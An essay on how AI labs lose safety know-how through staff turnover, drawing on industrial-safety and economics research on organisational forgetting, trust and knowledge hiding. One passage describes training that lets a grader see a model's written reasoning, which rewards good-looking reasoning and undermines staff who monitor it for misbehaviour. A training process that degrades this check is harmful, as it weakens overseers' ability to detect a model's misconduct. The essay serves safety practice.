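# Keeping Safety Know-How in AI Labs When Staff Move Often

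## What safety know-how is and how a lab can lose it

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's safety-relevant know-how is the practical knowledge its staff need to build, test and run those models safely, including why each safeguard exists and how it has failed before. Some of this knowledge is in documents and code, and the rest is in the heads of people who change employers often. Researchers in management and industrial safety have studied for decades how organisations lose such knowledge, though mostly in factories, chemical plants and offices.

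In an invented example, an engineer at a frontier lab maintains a check that runs before each round of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. The check takes a sample of attempts, scrambles the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, and confirms that the score stays the same. If the score changes, the grader has access to the reasoning. Training would then favour reasoning that looks good, and staff who read it for signs of misbehaviour could no longer rely on it. The engineer wrote the check after this happened in an earlier run and nobody noticed for two months. Then she takes a job elsewhere. Her successor finds a script that delays every run by forty minutes and has passed every time for a year. The only comment in the code is "do not skip". He asks two colleagues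 what it is for, and neither knows, so he deletes it and the next run goes smoothly.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, more than once. Redwood's guess is that this happened because nobody was directly responsible for preventing it, not because someone had left.

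The invented script is explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge in documents, code or data that a stranger could use. The engineer left with tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people have not written down and often cannot fully write down. She could have explained the check in three lines but never did. Her sense of when a pass looks suspicious is harder to write down, since she may not know what she is reacting to. For example, the scores might agree a little too neatly because the scrambling step has silently broken. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a proposal for AI assistants that pass knowledge between colleagues, counts both kinds as tacit, listing the rationale behind design decisions and awareness of past failures alongside informal rules of thumb. A rule about code comments would have preserved her explanation, but passing on her judgement would have required someone to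 work beside her for months.

Codification means turning what people know into documents, checklists, code or automatic checks. Sundaresan builds on a scheme by Nonaka and Takeuchi (1995) in which codification is part of a longer cycle. People pick up skill by working together (socialisation), put some of it into words (externalisation), merge the written pieces into something larger such as a manual (combination), and practise until they no longer need the manual (internalisation). In the invented case, externalisation stopped halfway because the engineer turned her lesson into code but left out the sentence that explained it.

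### Where a lab holds what it knows

Organisational memory is everything from its past that an organisation can still draw on. *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education* (Sune and Fernandez, 2009) divides the places that hold this memory into human and non-human ones. *Knowledge transfer in organizations* (Argote and Fahrenkopf, 2016) divides them more finely, into members, tasks, tools and networks. An AI lab can usefully look for its memory in five places: people, routines, documents, tools, and the staff's understanding of who knows what.

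People hold the reasons and the judgement. Routines are a team's habits, including steps that appear in no procedure. *Organisational Amnesia* (Berman and Wright, 2015), a paper on major accidents in long-established organisations, mentions workers who check that equipment is electrically isolated even though it is already tagged as isolated. Such a habit may well have begun after a near miss, but to a newcomer the check just looks redundant.

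Documents include incident write-ups and design notes, as well as more formal safety cases and system cards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A lab publishes a system card with a model to report how it tested the model and what it found.

Tools are in one way the most durable store of know-how, because a check or an alarm keeps working after everyone has forgotten why it exists. But a tool can also fail because people have forgotten its purpose. A safety newsletter from the chemical company ICI, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) keeps online, describes backup bolts on a seal. Engineers had set them 1/32 of an inch clear of the part they guarded, so that they wouldn't bear its pulsating load. Nearly 25 years after the original failure, two of the main bolts failed again, one of the backups failed too,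 and hydrocarbon leaked out. The gap had become too narrow or had disappeared, and nobody had been checking it regularly. The newsletter's lesson is that staff need to know why a safety device is set the way it is.

Transactive memory is a team's shared understanding of who knows what. Argote and Ren (2012) describe how it develops through shared work, as people watch each other perform tasks and gradually learn who is good at which. It also needs upkeep, and Sundaresan points out that this stops when people get busy. In the invented case, the successor asked two people before he deleted the check, but neither could send him to someone who had worked on the run that went wrong.

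### Four ways to lose it

Organisational forgetting is the unintended loss of knowledge an organisation once had.

Organisations often lose knowledge because nobody recorded it. Some people withhold what they know on purpose, but Sundaresan attributes most failures to share knowledge to staff not knowing who would benefit, having nothing to prompt them to share, and being too busy to put what they know into words. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* separates "failure to capture", the accidental loss of new knowledge, from "memory decay", the accidental loss of entrenched knowledge. Berman and Wright use medical terms to draw a similar distinction between an organisation that cannot form a memory of an accident and one that formed it but cannot recall it. Frontier labs change their training methods from one model to the next, so much of what their safety staff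 know is probably still new enough to be lost through failure to capture.

A lab can also lose know-how when staff leave. Turnover is the rate at which staff leave and the organisation replaces them. The retention rate is the share of a group of hires still in their jobs after a stated time. Trevor Kletz, an ICI engineer who became one of the best-known writers on chemical safety, held that organisations have no memory; in Macleod's summary, they lose valuable experience when people move on. As Sune and Fernandez note, the colleagues who stay and the knowledge in non-human stores can reduce the loss, and measured rates of forgetting differ widely between workplaces. A departure also damages transactive memory, because the person everybody asked is no longer there and colleagues may take a while to work out whom to ask instead.

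Knowledge can also fade through disuse, even when the people who hold it have not left. Berman and Wright describe a water treatment works whose diesel generators were designed as standby units, which staff would start by hand before a planned interruption to the power supply. Over the years, people came to think of them as emergency generators that would start automatically. When an off-site fault cut the grid supply without warning, the generators did not start, and staff could not then connect them to the dead switchboard, which prolonged the outage. A few long-serving employees then remembered what the generators had been for. Managers had been making decisions based on the mistaken idea for years, although these colleagues could have corrected it. In an AI lab, the same could happen to a procedure for withdrawing a model from service if staff last practised it two models ago.

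In the remaining case, the record exists, but nobody looks for it or nobody trusts it. Kletz thought this was usual in industrial accidents. Wood, Koutelos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, quote his view that companies mostly know how to prevent accidents but fail to use what they know. They give several reasons why written lessons go unused. Accident databases classify events in incompatible ways, which makes them hard to search. Many reports also stop at the immediate fault, such as a broken pipe, and omit the decision behind it, such as a cut to the maintenance budget, so even a diligent reader learns only to mend the pipe. Sundaresan adds that teams working apart coin different names for the same thing. If one team writes "grader leak" and another writes "reward contamination", a search for either term misses the other team's records.

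A new engineer may find a written warning and still have little basis for deciding whether it applies, because the page is undated, its author has left, and the lab has retired the model it describes. Circulating the page more widely would not help much either. Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (2020) distinguishes communicating a lesson from learning it, and counts a lesson as learned only when something has changed, for example when engineers have made a repeat of the accident impossible.

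AI assistants that search a lab's documents, code and messages together should make old records easier to find. Sundaresan considers them already highly effective at combining written knowledge, but they cannot find explanations that nobody wrote down.

### Forgetting and deliberate dropping

Some forgetting is also necessary, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, because old knowledge can trap a company in its past. Sune and Fernandez use the word "unlearning" only for intentional forgetting. AI labs have plenty to unlearn. For example, a check that engineers wrote for a model now out of service may slow every run and protect nothing. In *Trevor Kletz*, a mailing-list tribute, Spriggs (2013) recalls an example from one of Kletz's talks, in which people kept maintaining a safeguard years after the source of the hazard had gone.

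That crew and the successor in the invented case made opposite mistakes because neither knew what the safeguard was for. Although the successor chose to make the deletion, it still counts as forgetting because he did not know what he was giving up. A workable test is whether the person who drops a safeguard can state the original reason for it and explain why that reason no longer holds. Railway Technical (2012), a blog, passes on two rules from a civil engineering paper that would make the test easier to meet: find out why a procedure was introduced before abandoning it, and include the reason in every instruction, code and standard.

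### Trust, tenure and sharing rules

Whether people ask questions and share what they know depends on trust. A newcomer who is afraid of looking ignorant will not ask what a check is for, and an engineer who expects blame will write a vague account of a bad run or none at all. Wood and colleagues therefore treat mutual trust as a condition of learning from incidents. Where trust is poor, people may even engage in knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding knowledge that a colleague has asked for.

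Tenure, the length of time a person has worked in an organisation or team, limits how much they can have learned, and the limit is severe for rare faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that the grader can see the model's reasoning in one run out of 200, independently each time, and that the lab does 50 runs a year. An engineer with one year's tenure has a 0.995^50, or about 78%, chance of never having seen the check catch anything. After four years the chance is 0.995^200, or about 37%. So in a team where most people have been there for a year, most will have no first-hand reason to believe in the check. Long tenure is not enough by itself, as the generators at the water works showed, because somebody still has to ask the long-serving staff.

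Sharing rules determine who may receive knowledge. A lab might restrict an incident report to the team involved to protect security or trade secrets, and the engineer who inherits the affected code a year later may not be on that team. The barriers are higher between companies. Wood and colleagues list fear of legal consequences as one reason organisations don't share accident findings with outsiders.

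Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for weakness in another. Two engineers who trust each other still cannot discuss a report that only one of them has permission to read. Rapid turnover threatens both trust and tenure, since both take time to build. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) argues that constant movement harms AI labs because research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that last.

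### Why safety knowledge is especially exposed

When a lab loses a safety lesson, usually nothing happens, perhaps for years. If it lost some of its skill at training models efficiently, its bills would go up and somebody would investigate. The blog post *Can safety be defined as reliability* quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick's observation that people see nothing when reliability is achieved and so underestimate how difficult it is. A year of passes on the invented check could mean that the check was useless, or equally that the engineers were careful about what the grader could see because they knew the check was there.

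Meanwhile, anyone on the team can measure the forty minutes that the safeguard takes from every run. Berman and Wright describe how this imbalance weakens a safety limit, using the example of a cap on how much material a plant may hold. The designers set the cap cautiously. Going slightly over it does no visible harm, and staff gradually stop thinking of it as important, even while managers still enforce it. Then someone who needs more output asks for a higher cap, arguing that experience has shown the old one to be too conservative. The plant has a formal procedure for reviewing such changes, but it depends on the reviewers knowing why the cap was there, and by then that knowledge may have been lost.

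A lab is more likely to lose some kinds of safety know-how than others. Testers who try to talk a model into giving dangerous instructions often succeed, so the team keeps seeing why the tests exist. Knowledge that guards against rare or silent failures is more at risk, because the team seldom sees those failures.

### Loss to a lab and loss to the field

People who change jobs take knowledge with them. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that three researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, to return to OpenAI. Thinking Machines lost what they knew, OpenAI regained it along with whatever they had learned in between, and the field as a whole lost rather little. Economists call this movement of knowledge between organisations, for example through a job change, a knowledge spillover.

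Some know-how loses its value when a person changes labs. Argote and Ren stress that transactive memory depends on its context, and the same is true of much practical detail. The engineer in the invented case can tell her new colleagues that graders sometimes see information they shouldn't, and how to test for it. But she knows which parts of the old lab's system were prone to the fault, which is of little use to them, and her place in the old team's understanding of who knows what has no value anywhere else. A confidentiality agreement may keep her from passing on even the general lesson.

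A spillover of ordinary commercial know-how helps one firm at another's expense, but the public gains when a second lab learns to avoid a dangerous fault. That gain doesn't help people who use the first lab's models, because that lab now trains them without the check. The field loses the knowledge only when the last person who has it retires, moves to unrelated work or stays silent, and no usable record remains. Counting every departure as a loss to the field therefore overstates the damage, though most of what individual labs lose goes with people who stay in AI.

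## How fast organisations forget, and how much departures matter

Economists have tried to measure organisational forgetting from production records. If a shipyard needs more hours for this month's ship than for a similar one last year, it may have lost some of what it had learned. But it is hard to rule out everything else that could have slowed the work.

### Estimating a stock of knowledge

The method starts from the learning curve, which is the tendency of cost per unit to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, put the fall at about 14% per doubling for two recent American fighters. An ordinary learning curve treats experience as a running total of everything the firm has ever built, so experience can never go down. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace the running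 total with a stock that leaks:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of units the firm built in the month before, and λ is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no knowledge is lost and K is the running total of units built. Researchers look for the value of λ that best explains the recorded changes in productivity.

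Production records can reveal λ, as two hypothetical shipyards illustrate. One builds 10 ships a month for six months, while the other builds 20 a month for three months and then none for three. Both have built 60 ships, so if λ is 1 they should now be equally productive. If λ is 0.75, the steady yard has a stock of about 33 and the idle one a stock of about 20, so the idle yard should need noticeably more hours for its next ship.

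If a share λ of the stock survives each month, λ^n remains n months after production stops, and half is gone after ln 0.5 / ln λ months. The half-life is 2.4 months at a loss of 25% a month, 4.3 months at 15%, about 11 months at 6%, and about 23 months at 3%.

A yard loses experience even if it never stops building. At a steady output of q ships a month, its stock of experience settles at q/(1−λ), where monthly losses equal monthly gains. That is only four months' worth of output at a 25% monthly loss, however long the yard has been open, and about 33 months' worth at a 3% loss.

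Nobody observes K directly. In this model, anything that makes recent output predict productivity better than older output does will look like forgetting, even if nobody has forgotten anything.

### The shipyard debate

The best-known estimates of how fast organisations forget come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The ships suit this kind of study because 2,580 of the 2,708 were of one type, and 16 yards built them. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used data from 13 of the yards. By their estimate, as Bongers reports it, only 3.2% of the knowledge a yard had at the start of a year would remain at the end, which works out at a loss of 25% a month. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a range of 15% to 25% from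 a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo.

Staff turnover was an obvious possible cause of forgetting, so Argote, Beckman and Epple included hiring and departures in their model. They found no significant effect on productivity, according to López and Suñé in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) studied 36 pizza shops, where knowledge seemed to disappear faster than in most later studies of other organisations. They suspected high turnover was the reason, but their data did not support this.

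Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, then went back to the original records in the US National Archives, which were detailed enough to control for changes in what the yards were building. The estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier ones and, in Thompson's judgement, may well be zero.

Later writers take different numbers from this. Hidalgo, as kingcnut quotes him, puts the loss at 3% to 6% a month. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, cite Thompson for 35% of a yard's knowledge surviving a year, a loss of about 8% a month. Neither figure is very reliable, because the true rate could plausibly be zero.

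A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will need more hours per ship for a while, and in records that count only the number of ships, the extra hours look like lost skill. Product variety can also slow learning itself. Bongers found that the cost of the F-35A fell by only about 9% per doubling of output, and suggested this was because the manufacturer was building three versions of the aircraft at once. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson showed that estimates of learning in the yards also change once the model includes investment in machinery.

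Researchers have had a similar argument about aircraft manufacturing. Benkard (2000) estimated that about 60% of an aircraft maker's production knowledge survived each year. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports a challenge by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas. They looked at production costs around strikes, when assembly workers were away but supervisors and managers kept working. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal, which fits workers getting a little rusty but suggests the organisation itself forgot little. They then modelled the effects of parts shortages, strikes and the grounding of existing aircraft (airlines with grounded planes may demand spare parts from unfinished ones). These disruptions accounted for most of the rise in costs that earlier researchers had attributed to forgetting.

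The published estimates, converted to a common scale, are far apart:

| Setting and estimate | Share left after a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Pizza shops, Darr, Argote and Epple | 5% | 2.8 months |
| Ambulance companies, David and Brachet | 24% | 5.8 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson as David and Brachet cite it | 35% | 7.9 months |
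| Liberty ships, Thompson as Hidalgo cites it | 48% to 69% | 11 to 23 months |
| Aircraft, Benkard | about 60% | 16 months |

The fastest rates for ships are probably too high, since the estimates fell so much when researchers used better records. Using any row of the table as an AI lab's forgetting rate would be a mistake, because a lab changes its product with every new model, which would worsen the problem that misled the shipyard researchers. If a safety team takes longer to test this year's model, the team may have forgotten something, or the model may be harder to test.

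### What an ambulance company loses when someone leaves

Even with perfect controls, researchers can't tell from a whole firm's records whether know-how was lost because experienced people left or because the people who stayed were out of practice. David and Brachet separated the two using ambulance records that identify the paramedic on every call.

Their data cover about 613,000 trauma calls, such as car crashes, falls and shootings, in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They used the whole period to build each paramedic's history, and compared performance on calls from 2001 onwards, when the state also recorded which procedures the crew carried out. They measured performance by the time from alerting the crew to delivering the patient to hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. A shorter time is better, provided the crew still does the essential procedures, because patients cannot get definitive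 care in an ambulance. They adjusted for factors including the type of injury, the patient, the procedures and the time of day.

Ambulance data suit this kind of study because dispatchers send whichever unit is close and free, so paramedics with a good reputation don't attract the difficult cases. David and Brachet confirmed that a paramedic's experience was unrelated to most features of the calls. They also ran their model on the time between the emergency call and the alert to the crew, which paramedics cannot influence, and found no sign of learning or forgetting there.

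The model measures each company's experience in past calls and splits it by who handled them. If a paramedic stays, a share λ of their past experience still counts in the next quarter. If they leave, a smaller share γ still counts, perhaps because colleagues picked something up. A third parameter, μ, measures how much a newcomer's calls add to the company's experience compared with a veteran's. Researchers who have only company totals must in effect assume that λ equals γ, so that someone who left last year is as useful as someone still on the crew, and that μ is 1.

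David and Brachet estimated λ at 0.771 and γ at 0.369. This means that of every 100 calls' worth of past experience, about 77 still count after a quarter if the paramedic stays and about 37 if the paramedic leaves. Skill decay accounts for about 23 of the calls lost, and the departure for another 40. When a complete beginner replaces an average paramedic, David and Brachet attribute 62% of the loss to turnover and 38% to skill decay. Their estimate of μ was too imprecise to show whether newcomers' calls add less than veterans'.

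The 62% describes the experience of one person who leaves, whereas skill decay affects everybody. Suppose, with invented staffing figures, that a company has 100 equally experienced paramedics and 10 leave in a quarter. The company loses the equivalent of about 23 people's experience to decay in that quarter, and about another 4 to the departures. On these numbers, 57 people would have to leave before departures did as much immediate damage as lack of practice. The study is therefore not a reason to spend everything on retention, since regular practice would help the 90 people who stay.

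The study also suggests why earlier researchers found so little effect from turnover. They had only hiring and departure rates, which can be the same whether a company loses a veteran or a recent recruit. When David and Brachet used such rates in their own model, the apparent harm from turnover mostly disappeared once they compared each area with itself over time, but their estimates based on named individuals barely changed. The null results from the shipyards and pizza shops are therefore weak evidence that departures are harmless. The same reasoning suggests that an AI lab's published attrition figure is a poor measure of lost know-how without some information about what the leavers had worked on.

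Experience had a modest practical effect in the study. A paramedic with 50% more experience took roughly 40 seconds less per call, and each extra day since the last trauma call added about one second. Experience with other medical emergencies, such as strokes, had no detectable benefit for trauma calls. If safety skills are equally narrow, an engineer who spends a year on interpretability may be rusty at running dangerous-capability tests, even without having left the safety team.

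David and Brachet warn against applying their numbers to joint work, where nobody can say whose experience produced the result. Most safety work at a lab is joint work. Engineers leave their code behind when they go, which should make γ higher than it is for ambulance crews. But an estimate based on individual call times would miss the damage a departure does to transactive memory.

They also argue that new technology makes old experience obsolete, so a firm loses less when the person who had it leaves. Some of an expert's skill in testing last year's models would have become outdated even if they had stayed. I expect this to apply more to detailed techniques than to the reasons behind safeguards, which can stay relevant for several generations of models.

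### Newcomers, procedures and quality

A team can become less capable without losing anyone. López and Suñé studied a production line where workers cut salted cod with a mechanical saw, recording who worked each of 225 shifts and how long they had done the job. At first about three permanent employees ran the line, and they produced over 20% more than the company's standard for the hours worked (an efficiency above 1.2). The company then brought in temporary staff to meet seasonal demand, and the line grew to between six and ten people. Efficiency dropped to around 0.8 and recovered after most of the temporary workers had gone.

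The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same, so inexperience is the likely explanation. New workers were cautious near the blade. López and Suñé call the drop forgetting because they define forgetting as a fall in the group's average experience, though the permanent workers may have remembered everything. Their records cover only the line as a whole, so it is unclear whether the veterans also slowed down to help the others. If half the people on a shift were new and the veterans kept their old pace of 1.2, the newcomers must have averaged 0.4.

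Dilution of this kind is a plausible problem for a growing AI lab. If a safety team of ten people with an average tenure of three years hires ten more at once, its average tenure falls to eighteen months even though nobody has left. The cod-cutting line got its efficiency back quickly, but cutting cod takes weeks to learn. A lab whose newcomers need a year to learn why its safeguards exist would be diluted for much longer.

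Strict procedures can reduce the harm from turnover, at least for routine work. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied 48 months of records from the stores of a large US retail chain. Higher turnover was generally associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. This effect was pronounced in stores where managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, but absent where managers insisted on them. Managers who enforce procedures may also be better managers in other ways, so the procedures might not explain the whole difference.

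Ton and Huckman's result concerns work that repeats known tasks. Running an established test on each new model is fairly close to that, and a newcomer with a good checklist could probably do it. But deciding whether the test still measures the right thing is not repetitive work of this kind.

Most of these studies measure speed or cost, which are poor stand-ins for safety. Product quality is somewhat closer. In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015) examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains that suppliers had made through learning by doing, according to a University of Illinois summary. One of the researchers describes suppliers making improvements that then slowly degrade. This is much milder than the losses in the early shipyard studies, but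 it suggests that a firm cannot assume a quality problem will stay solved. An AI lab that fixes a flaw in its training process could also see old habits gradually return.

### When turnover helps

There is also a theoretical argument that an organisation can have too little turnover. The organisational theorist James March made it with a computer simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each of which is randomly either +1 or −1. Fifty members start with a random belief about each fact, which may be right, wrong or no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", meaning its official beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything. In each period:

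1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code takes a position that a member does not share, the member adopts it with a fixed probability. March calls this socialisation.
2. The code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, it may switch to their view. The probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the code's learning rate and k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't. With p at 0.5 and a margin of three, the code switches seven times out of eight.
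3. In the version with turnover, each member has a fixed chance of leaving, and a newcomer with fresh random beliefs takes the empty place.

Without turnover, everyone eventually agrees with the code and learning stops, even on facts that everyone has wrong. Fast socialisation makes this worse, because members give up their correct minority beliefs before the code can be updated to reflect them.

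Newcomers know less than the people they replace. On average, a newcomer is right about 10 of the 30 facts, wrong about 10 and undecided on the rest. But most of what the veterans know is already in the code. A newcomer picks up much of the code within a few periods while still holding some original beliefs. If enough of these are right where the code is wrong, the newcomer's beliefs are now more accurate overall than the code and can be used to correct it. March found that moderate turnover therefore improved the code when socialisation was fast. When socialisation was slow, members' beliefs stayed diverse anyway, and turnover mainly removed knowledge.

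The case for turnover is stronger when the world changes. March ran a version of his model in which facts occasionally flipped. Without turnover, the organisation's knowledge rose for a while and then declined, because everyone agreed and the code had no differing beliefs to learn from. A steady supply of newcomers prevented the decline.

Some safety work fits these assumptions well. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, quickly learn whether an attack works. A newcomer can try an odd idea the same day, and colleagues can see the result. Training methods also change often, so a team whose members all learned on the same two models may share outdated beliefs about where the dangers are.

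March's assumptions fit badly where failures are rare. His code can always identify the members who know more than it does, but a lab has no list of such people. In the invented case of the deleted check, nothing in the recent results would have shown that the departed engineer was better informed than her successor. The simulation also counts every wrong belief equally and lets the organisation correct it later without penalty. In a lab, a newcomer's mistaken belief that a safeguard is unnecessary could do serious damage before anyone corrected it. March's members can also adopt a belief in a single step, but people don't acquire tacit knowledge that way.

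So the simulation is a reason for a lab to want some new people, particularly on work with fast feedback. It doesn't give a target turnover rate, and it is a poor argument for letting the last person who remembers an old failure leave without a handover.

### Rare failures in production records

Productivity can rise while safety gets worse. At Calship, one of the largest Liberty shipyards, output per worker rose greatly. In the 1997 working paper version of his study of shipbuilders' learning, Thompson linked this partly to a decline in quality, measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Someone who saw only the yard's output figures would have thought it was getting better at building ships.

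Counting failures is a slow way to detect forgetting when failures are rare. The invented lab described earlier does 50 training runs a year and has a fault in one run out of 200. If it forgets something important and the fault rate doubles to one in 100, the chance of a year without faults falls from 78% to 61%, so a year without faults is still more likely than not. To have an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the lab would need more than thirty years of records, and it would have replaced its methods many times by then.

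David and Brachet could detect a difference of seconds because they had well over 100,000 ambulance calls. To estimate λ for its own safety know-how, a lab would have to measure something far more common than real failures. For example, it could plant harmless faults in its training code at regular intervals and record what share the staff catch, and whether that share falls after particular people leave.

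## Surveys and team experiments on trust, tenure and sharing

Researchers study whether people are willing to ask each other for help, and to give it, by surveying employees about their colleagues and by giving small teams a task in a laboratory. Production records can show that a firm has lost know-how, but they contain little evidence of that willingness.

### Whose advice people find useful

Sociologists call a close or frequent relationship a strong tie, and a distant or occasional one a weak tie. Close colleagues may take more trouble to explain what they know, while distant contacts may be more likely to know something new. Levin and Cross (2004), in *The Strength of Weak Ties You Can Trust*, tested whether trust could reconcile the two ideas.

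For *Trust and Knowledge Sharing*, Levin, Cross and colleagues (2004) surveyed 138 people who worked for an American drug maker, a British bank or a Canadian oil and gas producer. Each person thought of a recent project and rated the usefulness of the knowledge they had received from the people they asked for advice. The researchers separately measured competence-based trust, the belief that a colleague knows the subject, and benevolence-based trust, the belief that the colleague means well.

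Strong ties went with more useful knowledge, but the two kinds of trust accounted for the link. When Levin and Cross compared contacts whom people trusted equally, weak ties provided more useful knowledge. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that each point of closeness on a survey scale goes with 0.6 points more trust, and each point of trust with 0.5 points more usefulness. Closeness then adds 0.3 points of usefulness through trust. If each point of closeness also takes away 0.1 points because close colleagues know much the same things, knowledge from a colleague who is one point closer is still 0.2 points more useful on average. But if someone trusts two colleagues equally, knowledge from the one who is a point more distant is 0.1 points more useful.

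Levin, Walter and colleagues later argued that a contact who connects two otherwise separate groups is more valuable when the relationship is strong. In an AI lab, a former teammate who has moved to another department would be such a contact.

Levin and Cross also found that competence-based trust was especially important for tacit knowledge. This is likely because tacit knowledge is hard to check. An engineer can test a colleague's script by running it, but if he tells her that a batch of scores looks too neat, she has to rely on her opinion of his judgement. People who have just met have little basis for such an opinion, so a team with many newcomers may ignore good advice.

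A survey of 102 professionals at a Dutch financial organisation, *The impact of (low) trust on knowledge sharing* (2016), also found that trust mattered more for unwritten knowledge. But in this survey, trust based on personal feeling made more difference than trust based on a judgement of the colleague's reliability. The contrast may arise because the Dutch survey measured how much colleagues share, while Levin and Cross asked how useful the recipient found the knowledge. People may give more weight to a colleague's goodwill when deciding whether to share knowledge, and to a colleague's competence when deciding whether to act on it.

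The main weakness of the Levin and Cross survey is that the person who received the advice also judged its usefulness. People may rate an answer highly because they trust whoever gave it. This is a serious problem for safety work, because a confident but wrong explanation of why a check is no longer needed could also seem useful at the time.

Studies that compare trust with a team's performance depend less on one person's opinion of another. Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance* combined 84 studies of 5,582 real teams in education and business. The average correlation between trust and performance was 0.34, or 0.40 after correcting for imprecise measurement. Squaring these correlations shows that trust can statistically account for roughly 12% to 16% of the variation in performance. Part of this relationship may exist because performing well leads team members to trust each other.

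### Withholding and sharing

Knowledge hiding means withholding knowledge that a colleague has asked for, so it is narrower than a failure to share. Škerlavaj, Černe and Batistič (2023), in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations*, combined 131 studies covering 47,348 people. The table gives some of the correlations they found with hiding, corrected for measurement error. Psychological safety is the belief that one can take a risk, such as admitting a mistake, without suffering for it.

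| Correlated with knowledge hiding | Samples | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 9 | 2,940 | 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
| Psychological safety | 7 | 2,385 | −0.47 | −0.61 to −0.32 |
| Job insecurity | 6 | 1,547 | 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.64 |
| Competitive climate | 7 | 1,623 | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| Intention to leave | 6 | 3,808 | 0.20 | −0.04 to 0.45 |
| Knowledge sharing | 14 | 3,376 | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.17 |

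Each row draws on far fewer people than the headline total of 47,348. The result for distrust is the most consistent of the six. Škerlavaj and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between 0.35 and 0.51 in 80% of settings. For intention to leave, the same range is −0.11 to 0.52, so people who plan to quit may hide more knowledge in some workplaces and no more than anyone else in others. Intending to leave is also different from leaving, and the correlation doesn't measure what people do in their last weeks.

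Škerlavaj and colleagues write in their discussion that organisational climates don't seem to have a significant link with hiding. Their own figures contradict this for competitive climates, where the interval is well above or below zero. The figures are more reliable than the discussion on this point, and they suggest that an AI lab whose teams compete for computing time or credit has some reason to worry about hiding. Making people's work interdependent may not be enough to prevent hiding, because the correlation between the two was 0.02.

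Arain and colleagues published another meta-analysis, covering 104 studies and 31,822 people, just as Škerlavaj and colleagues were submitting theirs. Neither team knew of the other's work, but both drew on the same young field and must have used many of the same studies, so Arain's meta-analysis is only a partial check on Škerlavaj's.

Hiding and sharing have a near-zero correlation, so a lab could eliminate hiding and still lose what its staff know. Someone can answer every question honestly and still pass on very little, because nobody knows what to ask. In the invented case of the deleted check, the engineer hid nothing, and the lab could still lose what she knew.

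In *Antecedents of organizational knowledge sharing*, Witherspoon, Bergner and colleagues (2013) combined 46 studies with about 10,487 participants. People shared more, or intended to, when they had favourable attitudes to sharing, when they expected rewards for it and when the organisation's culture supported it, though the size of these effects varied a lot between studies. Witherspoon and colleagues also warn of a "cooperation bias". Most participants had volunteered to share knowledge with researchers, so they probably overestimated their willingness to share it with anyone else. The people who share least are presumably also the least likely to answer a questionnaire about sharing.

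Most of these surveys can't establish cause and effect. Distrust may lead people to hide knowledge, but discovering that a colleague has hidden something also reduces trust. Škerlavaj and colleagues describe a loop in which people who hide knowledge find that others withhold it in return. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out where such a loop starts. Calls for such research appear 54 times in the suggestions for future work from the studies in the meta-analysis. Only four studies had looked at whole teams.

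Newer surveys often have the same limitation. Zhang, Leng and Ran (2025), in *Trusted to share or tempted to hoard?*, surveyed 518 leader-employee pairs in 17 Chinese firms, in fields such as IT and pharmaceutical research, at a single point in time. Employees who scored one standard deviation higher on leader trust scored about 0.31 standard deviations lower on knowledge hiding. The paper defines leader trust as how reliable employees find their manager, but parts of its argument concern managers' trust in employees, so it is unclear which a company should try to improve.

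Zhang and colleagues also asked how strongly employees felt that their knowledge belonged to them. Leader trust appeared to help partly by raising job satisfaction, but this indirect effect was much weaker among employees with a strong sense of ownership (−0.06, compared with −0.17). Researchers at AI labs often build a reputation on a particular method, so some of them may well feel this ownership. If so, trusting their manager may not be enough to make them share what they know.

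### Years in the firm and years together

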